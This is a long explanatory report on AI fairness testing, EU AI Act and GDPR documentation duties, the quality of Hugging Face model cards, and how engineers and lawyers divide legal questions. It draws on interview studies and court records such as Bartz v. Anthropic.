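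Equal accuracy in each group isn't enough either. Imagine two groups of 100 applicants, each with 50 qualified people. The model's only errors are accepting ten unqualified people in the first group and rejecting ten qualified people in the second. Its accuracy is 90% in both groups, but it selects 60 people from the first and 40 from the second. A reader can detect this problem by asking how many people were wrongly accepted and how many were wrongly rejected in each group.

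**Deleting the protected attribute.** An engineer working in e-commerce and health care said their team had removed "sensitive attributes like city and gender" and found the model fairer. The paper doesn't explain how the team measured fairness. Removing the gender column helps to avoid disparate treatment, but it doesn't prevent disparate impact, because other columns can carry much of the same information.

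Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool is a well-known example, which according to a 2018 Reuters report marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineer's team was right to consider city as well, since where people live can indicate their ethnic origin. But a team that also deletes protected attributes from its test data can no longer check the model's results for discrimination. It should keep those attributes in a separate file and never give them to the model, and a reviewer should be able to ask for results by group.

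A computer science professor in the study correctly described comparing false positives between groups, but elsewhere named the F1-score as a main fairness metric. The F1-score combines two measures of how well a model finds positive cases, and it can show differences between groups only if someone calculates it for each group.

Even specialists have trouble with the terminology. Boufaied and colleagues first use statistical parity and demographic parity as two names for similar outcomes across groups, which is the usual meaning, but later describe them as conflicting goals. A team can avoid much of this confusion by printing the formula and the underlying counts beside each metric.

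**Running every metric and reporting the favourable ones.** A data science manager listed six measures their team had used, some of them through Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit. Using several measures is sensible because each can reveal a different problem, but choosing which results to report after seeing them is a mistake. The large employer in the worked example could truthfully report a ratio of 0.90 and an equal-opportunity gap of zero while leaving out the z of 7.1.

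The interviews contain little direct evidence of this. The closest case is a chatbot developer who rephrased test questions many times and picked the versions on which the chatbot reacted less to sensitive attributes. This wording may have improved the chatbot if the developer used it in the product's own prompts, but it would be weak evidence of fairness, because customers phrase questions in their own way. A reader can ask which metrics and test questions the team chose before the test, and ask for all the results.

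### Is it legal to collect protected attributes?

Most of these tests require a team to know which group each person belongs to. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people working in or near algorithmic fairness about their access to such data. Some had no access to any personal data, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and use it to check for discrimination. Participants also raised questions that legal permission would not settle, such as how to define ethnic categories and whether a company should guess people's demographics.

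Whether the law allows collecting protected attributes depends on the country, the industry and the attribute, so a general belief that the law forbids it is wrong. Large US employers have had to report the race and gender of their workforce for decades, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Rescission of Data Collection Leaves White House Review* (2026). In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending this reporting. Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that employers must keep collecting the data until there is a final rule. These reports cover employees, so an employer that wants to test a hiring model still needs data about applicants.

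Caution is more justified in US lending. Federal rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring mortgage applications. An engineer who moves from a recruitment company to a credit card company and reuses the old employer's demographic form could break the law.

In the EU, the rules for testing a model for discrimination depend on which attribute the team needs. The GDPR's special categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and a company may use such data only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so a team comparing a model's results for women and men doesn't need one of those exceptions, though it still needs a lawful basis and must follow the GDPR's other principles. Engineers who treat all protected attributes as special categories may skip a test they could lawfully run.

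The AI Act's 2024 text allowed providers of high-risk systems, as an exception, to use sensitive personal data for bias testing only when strictly necessary and under detailed conditions. The team must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must record why it needed the sensitive data, restrict access to them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends. An engineer who reads that bias testing is allowed and adds an ethnicity column to the general customer database would violate several of these conditions.

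Guessing people's ethnic origin from their names doesn't avoid the problem, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal sensitive information can also fall under the special categories. The guesses may also be wrong, which can hide a real gap or create a false one. Holstein and colleagues found that some teams have only coarser information, such as the demographics of a region. That can point to a problem but can't show how the model treats individual people.

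Another option is to ask volunteers for their data and explicit consent. Job applicants may feel they cannot refuse, which could make their consent invalid, so a separate paid test panel is safer. However, the panel may differ from real applicants, so a model that treats the panel fairly could still disadvantage applicants.

How a company uses demographic data matters as much as whether it may collect them. In 2025 the chair of the EEOC warned employers not to use such data to "facilitate unlawful employment discrimination", Morgan Lewis reports. A company can reduce the risk of misuse by giving the data only to the people who test the model, not to recruiters or the system that ranks applicants. If an auditor finds ethnic origin among the ranking system's inputs, the company will struggle to argue that it collected the data only to test for bias.

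## Documenting a model and claiming that it complies

The AI Act requires teams that build general-purpose models or high-risk systems to record what they built, which data they used and what their tests showed. These records must contain far more than a statement that the product complies, but developers who mention the Act on Hugging Face mostly write short statements of that kind.

### What a provider has to put in writing

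The European Commission's current text of *Article 53* gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. An open-source exemption can remove two of them.

| What the provider must have | Who gets to see it | Still required under the open-source exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | No |
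| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Nobody in particular, since Article 53 does not require publication | Yes |
| A summary of the training content | Everyone | Yes |

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, the source of its training data, the computation used in training and the model's energy consumption, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out a shorter list for companies that build on the model, including practical details such as the maximum input length. Providers have to write the public summary using a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

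Only the summary has to be public. A model card can therefore omit the energy figure without breaching the rules, because the provider may keep that figure on file for the AI Office.

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the documentation must cover the system's intended purpose, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin and labelling of the data, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. The provider must also keep test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The documentation also includes a declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally states that the system meets the requirements. These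 duties start in December 2027 for hiring tools.

### The open-source exemption

A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't have to write the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need an authorised representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

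The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the European Commission's (2025) non-binding guidelines, a licence fails if, for example, it allows only research or requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. The provider also may not make money from access to the model, for instance by offering it only on its own website with paid advertising, but it may charge for optional support.

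The information about use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a product. A developer who uploads weights under a compliant licence but leaves the model card empty has not met this condition, unless the information is public elsewhere.

The rule is clear that a model is not automatically exempt just because it can be downloaded for free on Hugging Face. It is less clear how licences that forbid particular harmful uses should be treated. The guidelines state that a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing under the same conditions. A later passage accepts safety-related restrictions that are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A developer whose licence forbids medical use cannot be sure which passage will determine whether the model is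 exempt. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis, lists open-source models among several areas where the scope of the duties is problematic.

A provider that wrongly relies on the exemption will have no technical documentation when the AI Office asks for it. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far the AI Office has mainly held technical discussions with companies, and it expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

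### What developers on Hugging Face write about the Act

The largest study of how developers refer to the Act is by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues (November 2026). They collected public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. This gave them about 4.2 million repository cards, a million discussions and more than 70 million commit messages (the notes developers attach to changes).

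The researchers searched these texts for "AI Act", "AIA", "Artificial Intelligence Act" and the regulation's number. The search matched 2,000 cards. Two people labelled each one independently, agreed on 95% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Many matches had nothing to do with the law, often because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. After the researchers removed these and all non-English cards, 1,394 remained, or 0.033% of all cards.

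On 1,128 of the 1,394 cards, the owner claimed to comply, assigned responsibility to somebody or classified the product under the Act. Another 137 cards belonged to resources for learning about the law, such as a model trained on its text. Only nine cards, including the one with the mistaken compute threshold, contained a claim that all or part of the Act did not apply.

Most of the compliance statements were a sentence or a short paragraph. One owner wrote that a licence supports responsible use "while ensuring compliance with applicable requirements", without explaining how a licence could ensure that. Another wrote that a system "may qualify as a high-risk AI system", but its provider has to determine whether it does. Others told users in the EU that the Act applies to their use of the model. This is a fair reminder if those users have duties under the Act, but a provider cannot transfer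 its Article 53 duties to them by adding a sentence to a model card.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements focus on who is responsible rather than on how anyone complies. They based this conclusion on reading the cards and did not count the different kinds of statement. They also did not check systematically how many cards came from the same owner, so a sentence that one company pasted into 200 cards would be counted 200 times.

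Developers rarely discussed the Act with each other. Only 41 discussions mentioned it in a relevant way, including one in which an owner explained the withdrawal of two image models. Someone alleged a violation in 15 discussions, but one user had started ten of these, and others reported that user as a spammer in three of them.

### Why silence proves little

Many owners who don't mention the Act may have no duties under it. The 4.2 million cards include about 1.45 million for demo applications and 730,000 for datasets, and publishing a dataset does not by itself create duties under Article 53. Among model cards, the share that mentions the Act is still only 0.05%, but many of the models do one narrow task, and many others are lightly modified versions of another company's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if the change is substantial,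 and even then has to document only the change.

Developers can also comply without naming the Act. The search would have missed a copyright policy on a company's website, or a training summary that never mentions the law. It also left out repositories that require users to request access. Some duties may not have started yet, since the Act's 2024 text gives providers until August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025.

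Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that a missing mention does not imply a violation, but still conclude that compliance documentation on the platform is insufficient. They may be right, but the 0.033% figure does not establish this, because the Act does not require cards to mention it, and nobody knows how many of the 4.2 million cards describe something it regulates.

The researchers suspect that some publishers stay silent because they count on the open-source exemption, but many of these publishers probably don't qualify. About a third of the three million model repositories in the study have no card, so the information about the model's use is missing unless the owner provides it elsewhere. Most models also declare no licence in machine-readable form, and a model with no licence at all doesn't meet the exemption's first condition.

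Large organisations are careless about licences too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 AI artifacts from 15 major organisations on Hugging Face, all labelled with permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0. Only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice. A licence may still be valid without its text, because the label may be enough to show what the owner intended, but a company that wants to reuse the model has less proof of its rights.

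None of these figures measures the share of general-purpose models that fail the conditions. The totals include an unknown number of student projects and abandoned experiments, most of which would have no obligations anyway. Even specialists can misstate the conditions. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues state them correctly in a footnote but later write that publishers must disclose information about the model's training, whereas Article 53 requires information about its use.

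### How much the cards contain

Other researchers have examined what cards contain, whether or not the owner mentions the Act. Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, analysed 11,682 Hugging Face datasets that had a card and at least 500 downloads, focusing mainly on privacy law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report that the study found 3.47% of the datasets (about 405) described their source data and 6.81% (about 796) had a section on bias and limitations.

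Less popular datasets probably have worse documentation. In an older count cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

In *The Operationalization Gap*, Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026) checked 29,000 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face and Zenodo, an archive for research data. They looked for a responsible person or organisation, a statement of where the data came from, and a way to trace it. Descriptions with all three were extremely rare, even among datasets that developers had used to train models. A company that trains a high-risk system on such a dataset has to describe the data's origin in its own technical documentation, and usually won't find that information in the dataset's description.

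Model cards are more complete, at least on technical matters. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 of them and recorded which topics each one covered.

| Topic | Cards that cover it |
|---|---|
| Architecture, evaluation metrics, computing requirements | More than 90% each |
| Safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Uses the model is not meant for | About 60% |
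| Interpretability | About 20% |

Many owners who covered safety or bias did so only superficially. The cards had 947 different section names, and usage information appeared under 97 of them. A program that searches for a heading such as "Limitations" will therefore miss cards that discuss limitations under another name, which is a reason to be cautious about any automated count.

The percentages above refer to topics that the study's researchers found in the cards, although Mojica-Hanke and colleagues describe the study as scoring 100 cards against Annex IV. Annex IV was one of two starting points for a separate scorecard, which three language models applied to 50 AI models. Some leading companies, including xAI and Anthropic, reached about 80% "compliance", while most providers scored below 60%.

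These scores do not measure compliance with the AI Act. Annex IV covers high-risk systems, while general-purpose models come under Annex XI. The scorecard also gives 45% of its points to safety evaluations and critical risks, including topics that Annex IV doesn't name, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A product manager who reported such a score as "80% compliant with the EU AI Act" would be making a false claim.

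### Evidence rebuilt for the auditor

Auditors and regulators can ask for more than a public card. Wang, Groth, Irion and Harmouch asked the practitioners in their Amsterdam interviews how they would respond to such a request. Many could show accuracy checks and some bias tests but admitted they would struggle to produce complete documentation. A data engineer said the team could present only "what we tested last month", not what had happened at every step.

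Participants usually wrote documentation after the work was done, and it soon went out of date. The same engineer's team drew diagrams of where its data came from only when something had gone wrong. Others kept records in code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis, and noticed during audits that the records contradicted each other. A reviewer can check for this before an audit by comparing one fact, such as the latest date in the training data, across the code, the wiki and the model card.

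A data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the team's technical work in plain language. Banks also answer to financial regulators, so the AI Act may account for little of this effort. Two participants said that AI assistants could summarise code for such documents but could not keep the documents up to date as the system changed, so their teams went back to editing by hand.

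These practitioners knew that auditors would want evidence, but they did not routinely save records as they worked. The signed test reports in Annex IV will make saving records more important. A team can redraw a data diagram a year later, but if it did not keep a test's results, it would have to run the test again before it could honestly sign a report. By then, the version of the model that it tested may no longer exist.

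### Turning a claim into something a reader can check

Suppose an invented company, Lindenbach, publishes a language model with one sentence about the law on its card: "This model is fully compliant with the EU AI Act." A reader cannot tell which duties the company has in mind or where to look for evidence. If Lindenbach has done the work, it could write this instead:

> Lindenbach GmbH released version 2.1 of this model in the EU on 3 November 2026. Lindenbach treats it as a general-purpose AI model because it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions on many subjects. The estimated training compute is 1.26 × 10²³ operations, below the 10²⁵ at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Lindenbach relies on the open-source exemption in Article 53(2). The weights and the full Apache 2.0 licence are in this repository. The sections "Architecture", "How to use the model" and "Limitations"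 contain the information the exemption requires. The files "training-summary" and "copyright-policy" cover the two remaining duties, and Lindenbach last updated both on 28 October 2026. Lindenbach has not assessed the model for high-risk uses such as hiring. The compliance officer answers legal questions at the address below.

A reader can check most of this in 15 minutes. They can see whether the licence is complete and search it for "non-commercial" and "monthly active users", two common terms that would end the exemption. The limitations section should describe real weaknesses, and the training summary should follow the Commission's template. The reader can also recalculate the compute estimate from the number of parameters and training tokens.

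An outsider can rarely confirm that the training summary is complete, or that Lindenbach respected website owners who had opted out of having their content used. The AI Office can request information about both, and its staff can learn from the more specific statement which version, files and person to ask about. The added detail also makes later mistakes easier to spot. If Lindenbach releases version 2.2 under a research-only licence and copies the old text onto the new card, anyone who opens the licence can see that the exemption no longer applies.

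## Dividing legal questions between engineers and lawyers

Choosing a lawful basis or writing an accurate model card takes knowledge of both the law and the system, and few people have both. In most companies, a legal question therefore passes through several people, each of whom knows only what the previous person told them.

### How a question travels through a company

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to use customers' messages to the support team to improve the model that chooses which adverts customers see. Advertising is a new purpose for those messages, so a lawyer would probably object unless the customers consented. The table shows who at the shop handles the question at each stage.

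| Step | What happens | What goes missing | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The engineer asks the product manager whether a model may use support messages | The purpose, because the engineer thinks only the type of data matters | The question names the data but no purpose |
| Interpreting | The lawyer assumes that the model is a support chatbot and agrees, provided the team anonymises the messages | The chance to object to advertising | The approval doesn't describe the model |
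| Writing a requirement | The product manager creates a task: "Remove names from messages" | The legal meaning of "anonymise", which is much stricter | The task doesn't include the lawyer's answer |
| Checking | A colleague confirms that the names are gone | A comparison between the finished model and the legal advice | Nobody can say who made that comparison |

The shop now uses support messages for advertising and has a legal approval on file. The messages still contain customer numbers, so they are personal data. Legal training might have led the engineer to mention advertising, but the lawyer could also have prevented the mistake by asking what the model does.

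### Where meaning disappears

In *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that*, Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues (2024) studied this path in ordinary software development. They interviewed ten developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators, such as product owners and project managers. They recruited the participants, who came from 16 countries, on the freelancing platform Upwork in autumn 2022. They added the coordinators after the first ten interviews because participants had described them as the link between the other two groups.

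Nineteen of the 20 developers and privacy experts said they often communicated through someone in a leading position. All ten coordinators received requirements from privacy experts and forwarded them to developers, although their background was in software rather than data protection law. In the most common arrangement, an outside expert wrote the requirements and was not available for questions afterwards. In other arrangements, the two sides exchanged comments on the requirements document or spoke directly.

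Developers also have to tell the expert what the product does, which data it collects and which other companies receive the data. Half of the experts said that missing information made their work harder. Experts, in turn, have to explain their legal questions, or developers must guess part of what they mean. One product owner said that a ten-word legal question often turned into five or six simpler ones once the expert explained it.

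A coordinator can also pass on a rule that doesn't exist. The same product owner said that suppliers had to be in the EU and that data could not leave it. The GDPR contains no such general ban. It allows transfers under certain conditions, such as when the European Commission has found that the destination country protects personal data adequately. The company may have had a stricter policy of its own, but developers who hear it described as law may reject lawful suppliers without asking anyone.

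Horstmann and colleagues also asked participants to think aloud about sample requirements. One called for "access control" on a database. Six coordinators could not tell what the team was supposed to build, and seven developers wanted a clearer definition, such as which users could see which parts of a table. Developers coped better with a limit on how long the company keeps data, and nine of the ten could describe technical details of implementing the requirements.

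Seven developers said they would not expect to receive a requirement banning the use of data for advertising, because they had no control over advertising. But developers often do control which systems receive the data. If they leave the ban to a marketing department that doesn't know where its data come from, nobody enforces it. This is more likely when people confuse privacy with security, as they often do. Eight coordinators brought up encryption and authentication when the interviewers asked about privacy, but a company can encrypt its customer database and still use it for an unlawful purpose.

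Checking compliance was the weakest step. Eight of the ten experts relied on other employees to tell them whether the team had met the requirements, and five said they lacked the technical skills to check for themselves. Five said there was no verification process. "It's normally just sent out and then that's it," said a barrister who advises on technology contracts. Three coordinators tested access control by creating dummy accounts. These tests can show that the restrictions work as designed, but a lawyer may still have to say whether the right people have access.

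These interviews may exaggerate the problem for companies with their own legal department, because freelancers and part-time staff reported more trouble getting context. On the other hand, about half of the invited developers declined, and those who took part may care more about privacy than most.

### When each side relies on the other

In their Amsterdam interviews, Wang and Groth found a similar gap among people who build machine learning systems. A data analyst at a transport company said the data team had expected the legal team to review certain procedures, but "Legal thought we were controlling it," so neither team was reviewing them.

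The analyst is the only source for what the lawyers believed, because the study didn't include anyone from that company's legal team. A manager can check for the same problem by asking each team separately who approves new data sources. If each team names the other, probably nobody is approving them.

Participants said that data and legal teams usually cooperated informally and only when something required it, such as an approaching audit. By then it was hard to change the pipeline or the model's features. Both teams wanted to be involved earlier. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to take data protection measures when they decide how to process data, as well as during the processing itself. A company that first consults a lawyer just before launch may already have failed to meet this duty.

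Early legal advice is risky if a team treats it as permission for everything that follows. The evidence for this habit comes from a compliance specialist in the Amsterdam interviews who was describing other people, so it reflects a reviewer's view rather than engineers' own explanations. The lawyer approved only a particular use of particular data. This mistake is harder to make if the written approval lists the changes that require a new review, such as another data source or purpose.

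In the companion survey, Wang and colleagues compared practitioners who worked with legal teams to those who did not. The figures are averages for the data protection topics that respondents selected.

| | Work with legal teams | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Topics they knew | 3.81 | 1.94 |
| Topics they felt responsible for | 2.40 | 1.26 |

Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The survey can't show that working with lawyers caused people to know more, though Wang and colleagues call collaboration "transformative". Industry could explain part of the difference. Respondents in health care engaged with 4.5 topics on average, compared with 1.8 in manufacturing. A health company may be more likely both to employ lawyers and to hire people who already know the rules. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, and nobody tested it.

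People in both groups felt responsible for roughly two thirds as many topics as they knew (63% and 65%). The comparison is approximate because fewer people were asked about responsibility. It suggests that people who work with lawyers recognise more legal topics but don't feel responsible for a larger share of them. This may be sensible if somebody else in the company handles the rest.

### What companies lacked under the AI Act

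Koh, Grosse and Apruzzese interviewed 21 companies for *Voices from the Frontline* (2024), while the AI Act was still a draft. The companies mostly welcomed the law but said they needed more staff and information to prepare for it, and they wanted more detailed rules and more input from AI experts. According to a summary by Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025) in *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, some also worried about unclear legal interpretations, and the companies needed better access to legal advisers. The interviews are a useful record of what companies expected, but they give little evidence of what companies did, since there was no final text to comply with.

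Lawo and colleagues interviewed seven people in July and August 2024, around the time the Act entered into force. All seven were men living in Germany who considered themselves experts in the field. Most had management roles, and only one had the job title of engineer.

Some of their difficulties came from unclear rules. They could not always tell which risk class a system belonged to. One participant wondered whether a required role was a round-the-clock job or only meant looking at a report on Mondays. Another complained that nobody had defined "human-centric AI". The missing definition matters less than he thought, because promoting human-centric AI is one of the Act's general aims. Providers have to meet the specific duties in its articles rather than prove that a product is human-centric.

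A product manager at a large software company made a clearer mistake when he said that the Act did not provide for anyone to check compliance. The 2024 text gives national authorities the power to investigate and fine companies, although none of its duties applied yet when the interviews took place. A manager who believes that nobody will check may postpone work that the law will require.

Some participants had already taken practical steps. One described estimating the risk class of products already on the market while the Act was still being drafted, and another had a flowchart for deciding whether the Act affected a process. Companies with established GDPR procedures could build on them. Outside help was harder to get. A participant at an IT company with more than 100,000 employees said specialised law firms had a "huge waiting list" and there was no budget for one. The paper also lists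 dedicated compliance roles as a solution, but participants mostly described these as roles companies still needed.

Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, examined the AI Act's requirement that people who use a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. After contacting 50 people, they interviewed eight experts in Europe with legal, compliance and technical backgrounds between December 2024 and March 2025.

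The participants said there was no agreed definition of explainability and that few companies had staff who could apply the technical methods well. One said SHAP, a common tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, was too technical for most users. Suppose a recruiter sees a chart showing that "years in last job" lowered an applicant's score by 0.12. Even if the figure is correct, the recruiter can't tell from it whether the score is reliable or when to overrule it. An engineer who reduces the legal duty to adding SHAP charts can add them and still not meet it. Several participants feared that companies would settle for superficial explanations of this kind.

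Two participants also said that making a model easier to interpret reduces its accuracy. This can happen if a team replaces a complex model with a simpler one, but SHAP explains a finished model without changing its predictions. A team that refuses to provide any explanation for fear of losing accuracy has therefore misunderstood the technical options rather than the law. The experts recommended industry-specific rules and supervised trials with regulators, but the paper doesn't report what their own organisations had done.

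### How much law engineers need

One view is that engineers need to know the law because they make many of the decisions it governs. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* that developers increasingly have to make privacy decisions while designing a system. If lawyers join a project late and can't read the code, an engineer's mistake may go unnoticed.

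The opposing view is that engineers need only recognise when to ask a lawyer. The best evidence for this is the 2011 health software experiment, in which students missed most of the non-compliant requirements despite a lecture on compliance. The students were not professionals, but a short course is unlikely to make engineers reliable judges of whether a system is lawful.

However, people often don't ask experts for help. *Visualizing Privacy-Relevant Data Flows in Android Applications* (2025) cites research in which developers often failed to meet privacy requirements and rarely contacted privacy experts. In the Siemens study of an AI Act questionnaire, few users opened the expert's contact details either.

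Engineers who do have doubts may still keep quiet. Six of the privacy experts interviewed by Horstmann and colleagues said developers saw them as disruptive, and one said, "You're always seen as the blocker." An engineer who expects a lawyer to stop the project has a reason not to ask. Others don't know whom to ask. The lead engineer in the German interviews thought many programmers had no overview of the AI Act's requirements and no obvious place to get information.

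Lawyers have gaps in their own knowledge, which weakens the case for leaving everything to them. Two developers in the Upwork interviews complained that privacy experts lacked technical knowledge, and half of the experts admitted they could not check an implementation. One of the 16 data protection officers and legal experts interviewed for the Android paper said that developers and lawyers live in "two completely different worlds". The AI Act is expanding the responsibilities of compliance officers and in-house lawyers, according to Passador (2025) in *The EU AI Act’s Silent Impact on Corporate Roles*. appliedAI's *AI Act Governance* adds that companies are unsure which skills the work requires.

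None of these studies compared teams whose engineers had learned the law with teams whose engineers had learned when to call a lawyer. The evidence suggests, however, that knowing when to call a lawyer takes more legal knowledge than it first appears. The engineer in the advertising example could not have asked a useful question without knowing that a new purpose matters, but would have needed to know far more to decide whether that purpose was lawful. Engineers can realistically learn which changes raise a legal question, such as a new data source, a new group of users or a different use of the output.

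Lawyers need about as much technical knowledge as engineers need legal knowledge. They should know that a model's features can carry information from data the team has deleted, and that removing names rarely makes data anonymous. They also need to ask what a system does before they approve the data it uses.

Checking compliance requires both legal and engineering knowledge. At the online shop, the lawyer could decide that neither support messages nor anything calculated from them may reach the advertising model. An engineer could then write an automatic test that traces each of the model's inputs to its source and blocks the release if any comes from the support database. The lawyer can read the resulting list of sources without reading the code, and the engineer doesn't have to work out what the GDPR says about advertising.

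## Deciding to launch, limit or withhold a product

An automatic test can block a release, but a product manager or executive can usually override it. That person may launch the product anyway, limit it to certain countries or uses, or withhold it. In the best-documented cases where the decision turned out badly, somebody usually knew about the legal problem beforehand, though outsiders often assume that the team misunderstood the law.

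### Four causes of a bad decision

| Cause | Invented example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The team doesn't know a clear rule | A retailer drops a chatbot because it thinks EU law bans them in customer service, when the chatbot only has to identify itself as AI | Correct information |
| The rule is unclear | A developer can't tell whether a licence that forbids medical use rules out the open-source exemption, and withholds the model | Guidance or a court ruling |
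| Someone knows the rule but is overruled | A compliance officer warns that a dataset has no lawful basis, and the sales director launches anyway | Giving the officer a veto, or making violations more costly |
| The company cites the law for a decision it made on other grounds | A company closes an unprofitable app and announces that regulation forced it to | Evidence about the real reason |

We can test whether ignorance caused a decision by asking whether the team would have decided differently if it had known the rule but had the same deadline, budget and managers. The retailer would have kept its chatbot if it had known the rule, so ignorance was the cause. The sales director had already heard the rule from the compliance officer, so a course on data protection would probably have changed nothing. The test doesn't work for the developer with the unusual licence, because nobody could have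 told them the right answer.

A decision to launch or withhold a product should be judged by the rule in force on the day it was made. Suppose a company gave up a CV-screening product in 2025 because it could not meet the AI Act's high-risk duties by August 2026. The EU has since moved that deadline to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by then comes under the duties only if the provider substantially modifies it later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The company now looks overcautious, but it was right about the law at the time.

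The test also has to be about the person who made the decision. If an engineer knew the rule but the executive who approved the launch did not, more training for engineers would be pointless, while a two-line warning to the executive might have changed the decision.

Documents from before the decision are the best evidence of what people believed. It also helps to know what the company did in countries without the rule, or after a regulator clarified it. A public statement is weaker evidence, because the company chooses which reason to give.

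### Six decisions compared

Two of the decisions below come from interviews and four from named companies. Stability AI makes image generators, and LibGen is an online library of pirated books.

| Decision | Belief behind it | Actual rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team launches a model that works worse for one group | The team should fix the gap, but the business wants the model live | A gap is not automatically unlawful, but the company may have to justify it | Worse results for that group and a possible discrimination claim |
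| An engineer experiments with a dataset of unknown origin | The experiment falls short of the GDPR but may improve the model | Personal data need a lawful basis even in an experiment | An authority could order the company to delete the data or the model |
| Anthropic downloads millions of pirated books | The copies are pirated, but buying books would be slow | In 2025 a judge accepted the training but not the pirated library | A $1.5 billion settlement |
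| Meta trains models on books from LibGen | The copies are pirated, and licences are hard to get | Unsettled; another judge ruled for Meta on the training in 2025 | Meta won on that point, but other authors can still sue |
| Stability AI withdraws Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | AI Act requirements are coming in 2026 | No rule required withdrawal | Projects that used the models stopped working |
| Meta withholds some models from the EU | European regulation is unpredictable | No rule banned the release, but the law on training data was unsettled | Developers in the EU may not build on the models |

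### Launching despite a known problem

In Wang and Groth's Amsterdam interviews, a data scientist at a bank described what happens when a deployed model turns out to perform worse for one group: "We want to fix it, but the business still wants the model live." The data scientist was responding to a hypothetical scenario, so the quotation describes what usually happens at the bank rather than a particular launch.

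More legal knowledge would not have changed this data scientist's view, since they already wanted to fix the model. It might have changed the views of the managers they were negotiating with, but Wang and Groth did not interview those managers. Most likely, people who knew about the problem were overruled.

The launch may also have been lawful, if the bank had a good reason for using the model and no alternative that would do less harm. If the model assesses credit applications, anti-discrimination law already applies, though the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet. A manager who knows about the gap and launches anyway should at least record why the bank needs this model now.

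Participants said that repairs often required new data, redesigned features or special tests, and sometimes made the model less accurate overall. Teams rarely had clear criteria for when a repaired model was good enough, which made the work easy to postpone. A team can avoid some of this by setting the largest acceptable gap before training. A reviewer can then check whether the model exceeded it and, if so, who signed the exception.

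A retail engineer might try out a dataset of unclear origin despite knowing that the experiment would break the GDPR, so this willingness to experiment did not come from ignorance. Another participant also recognised the risk, calling such data "a time bomb" if the team cannot trust its source.

Some participants reported the same pattern with security. Their teams sometimes gave people broad access to data to speed up development, even when this conflicted with company policy.

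### What court records show about Anthropic and Meta

Two copyright cases in California have produced unusually direct evidence of what AI company staff believed, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages that staff might not reveal in an interview.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of the Claude models for copying their books. According to Judge William Alsup's order of 23 June 2025, a co-founder downloaded a collection of about 197,000 books in early 2021 and at least five million more from LibGen that June, knowing that both sources were pirated. The company could have bought the books, but it wanted to avoid what its chief executive called a "legal/practice/business slog".

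Someone can know that a copy is pirated without knowing that the law forbids a company to use it. Some staff may have believed that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, covered everything they did. Alsup ruled that training the models was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works.

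According to the order, Anthropic became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", and in 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to obtain books in other ways. It then spent millions of dollars on printed copies. This suggests that stronger legal concern in 2021 might have changed the original decision. But Anthropic had far more money by 2024, and it kept the pirated files after its doubts began, so greater legal awareness explains only part of the change.

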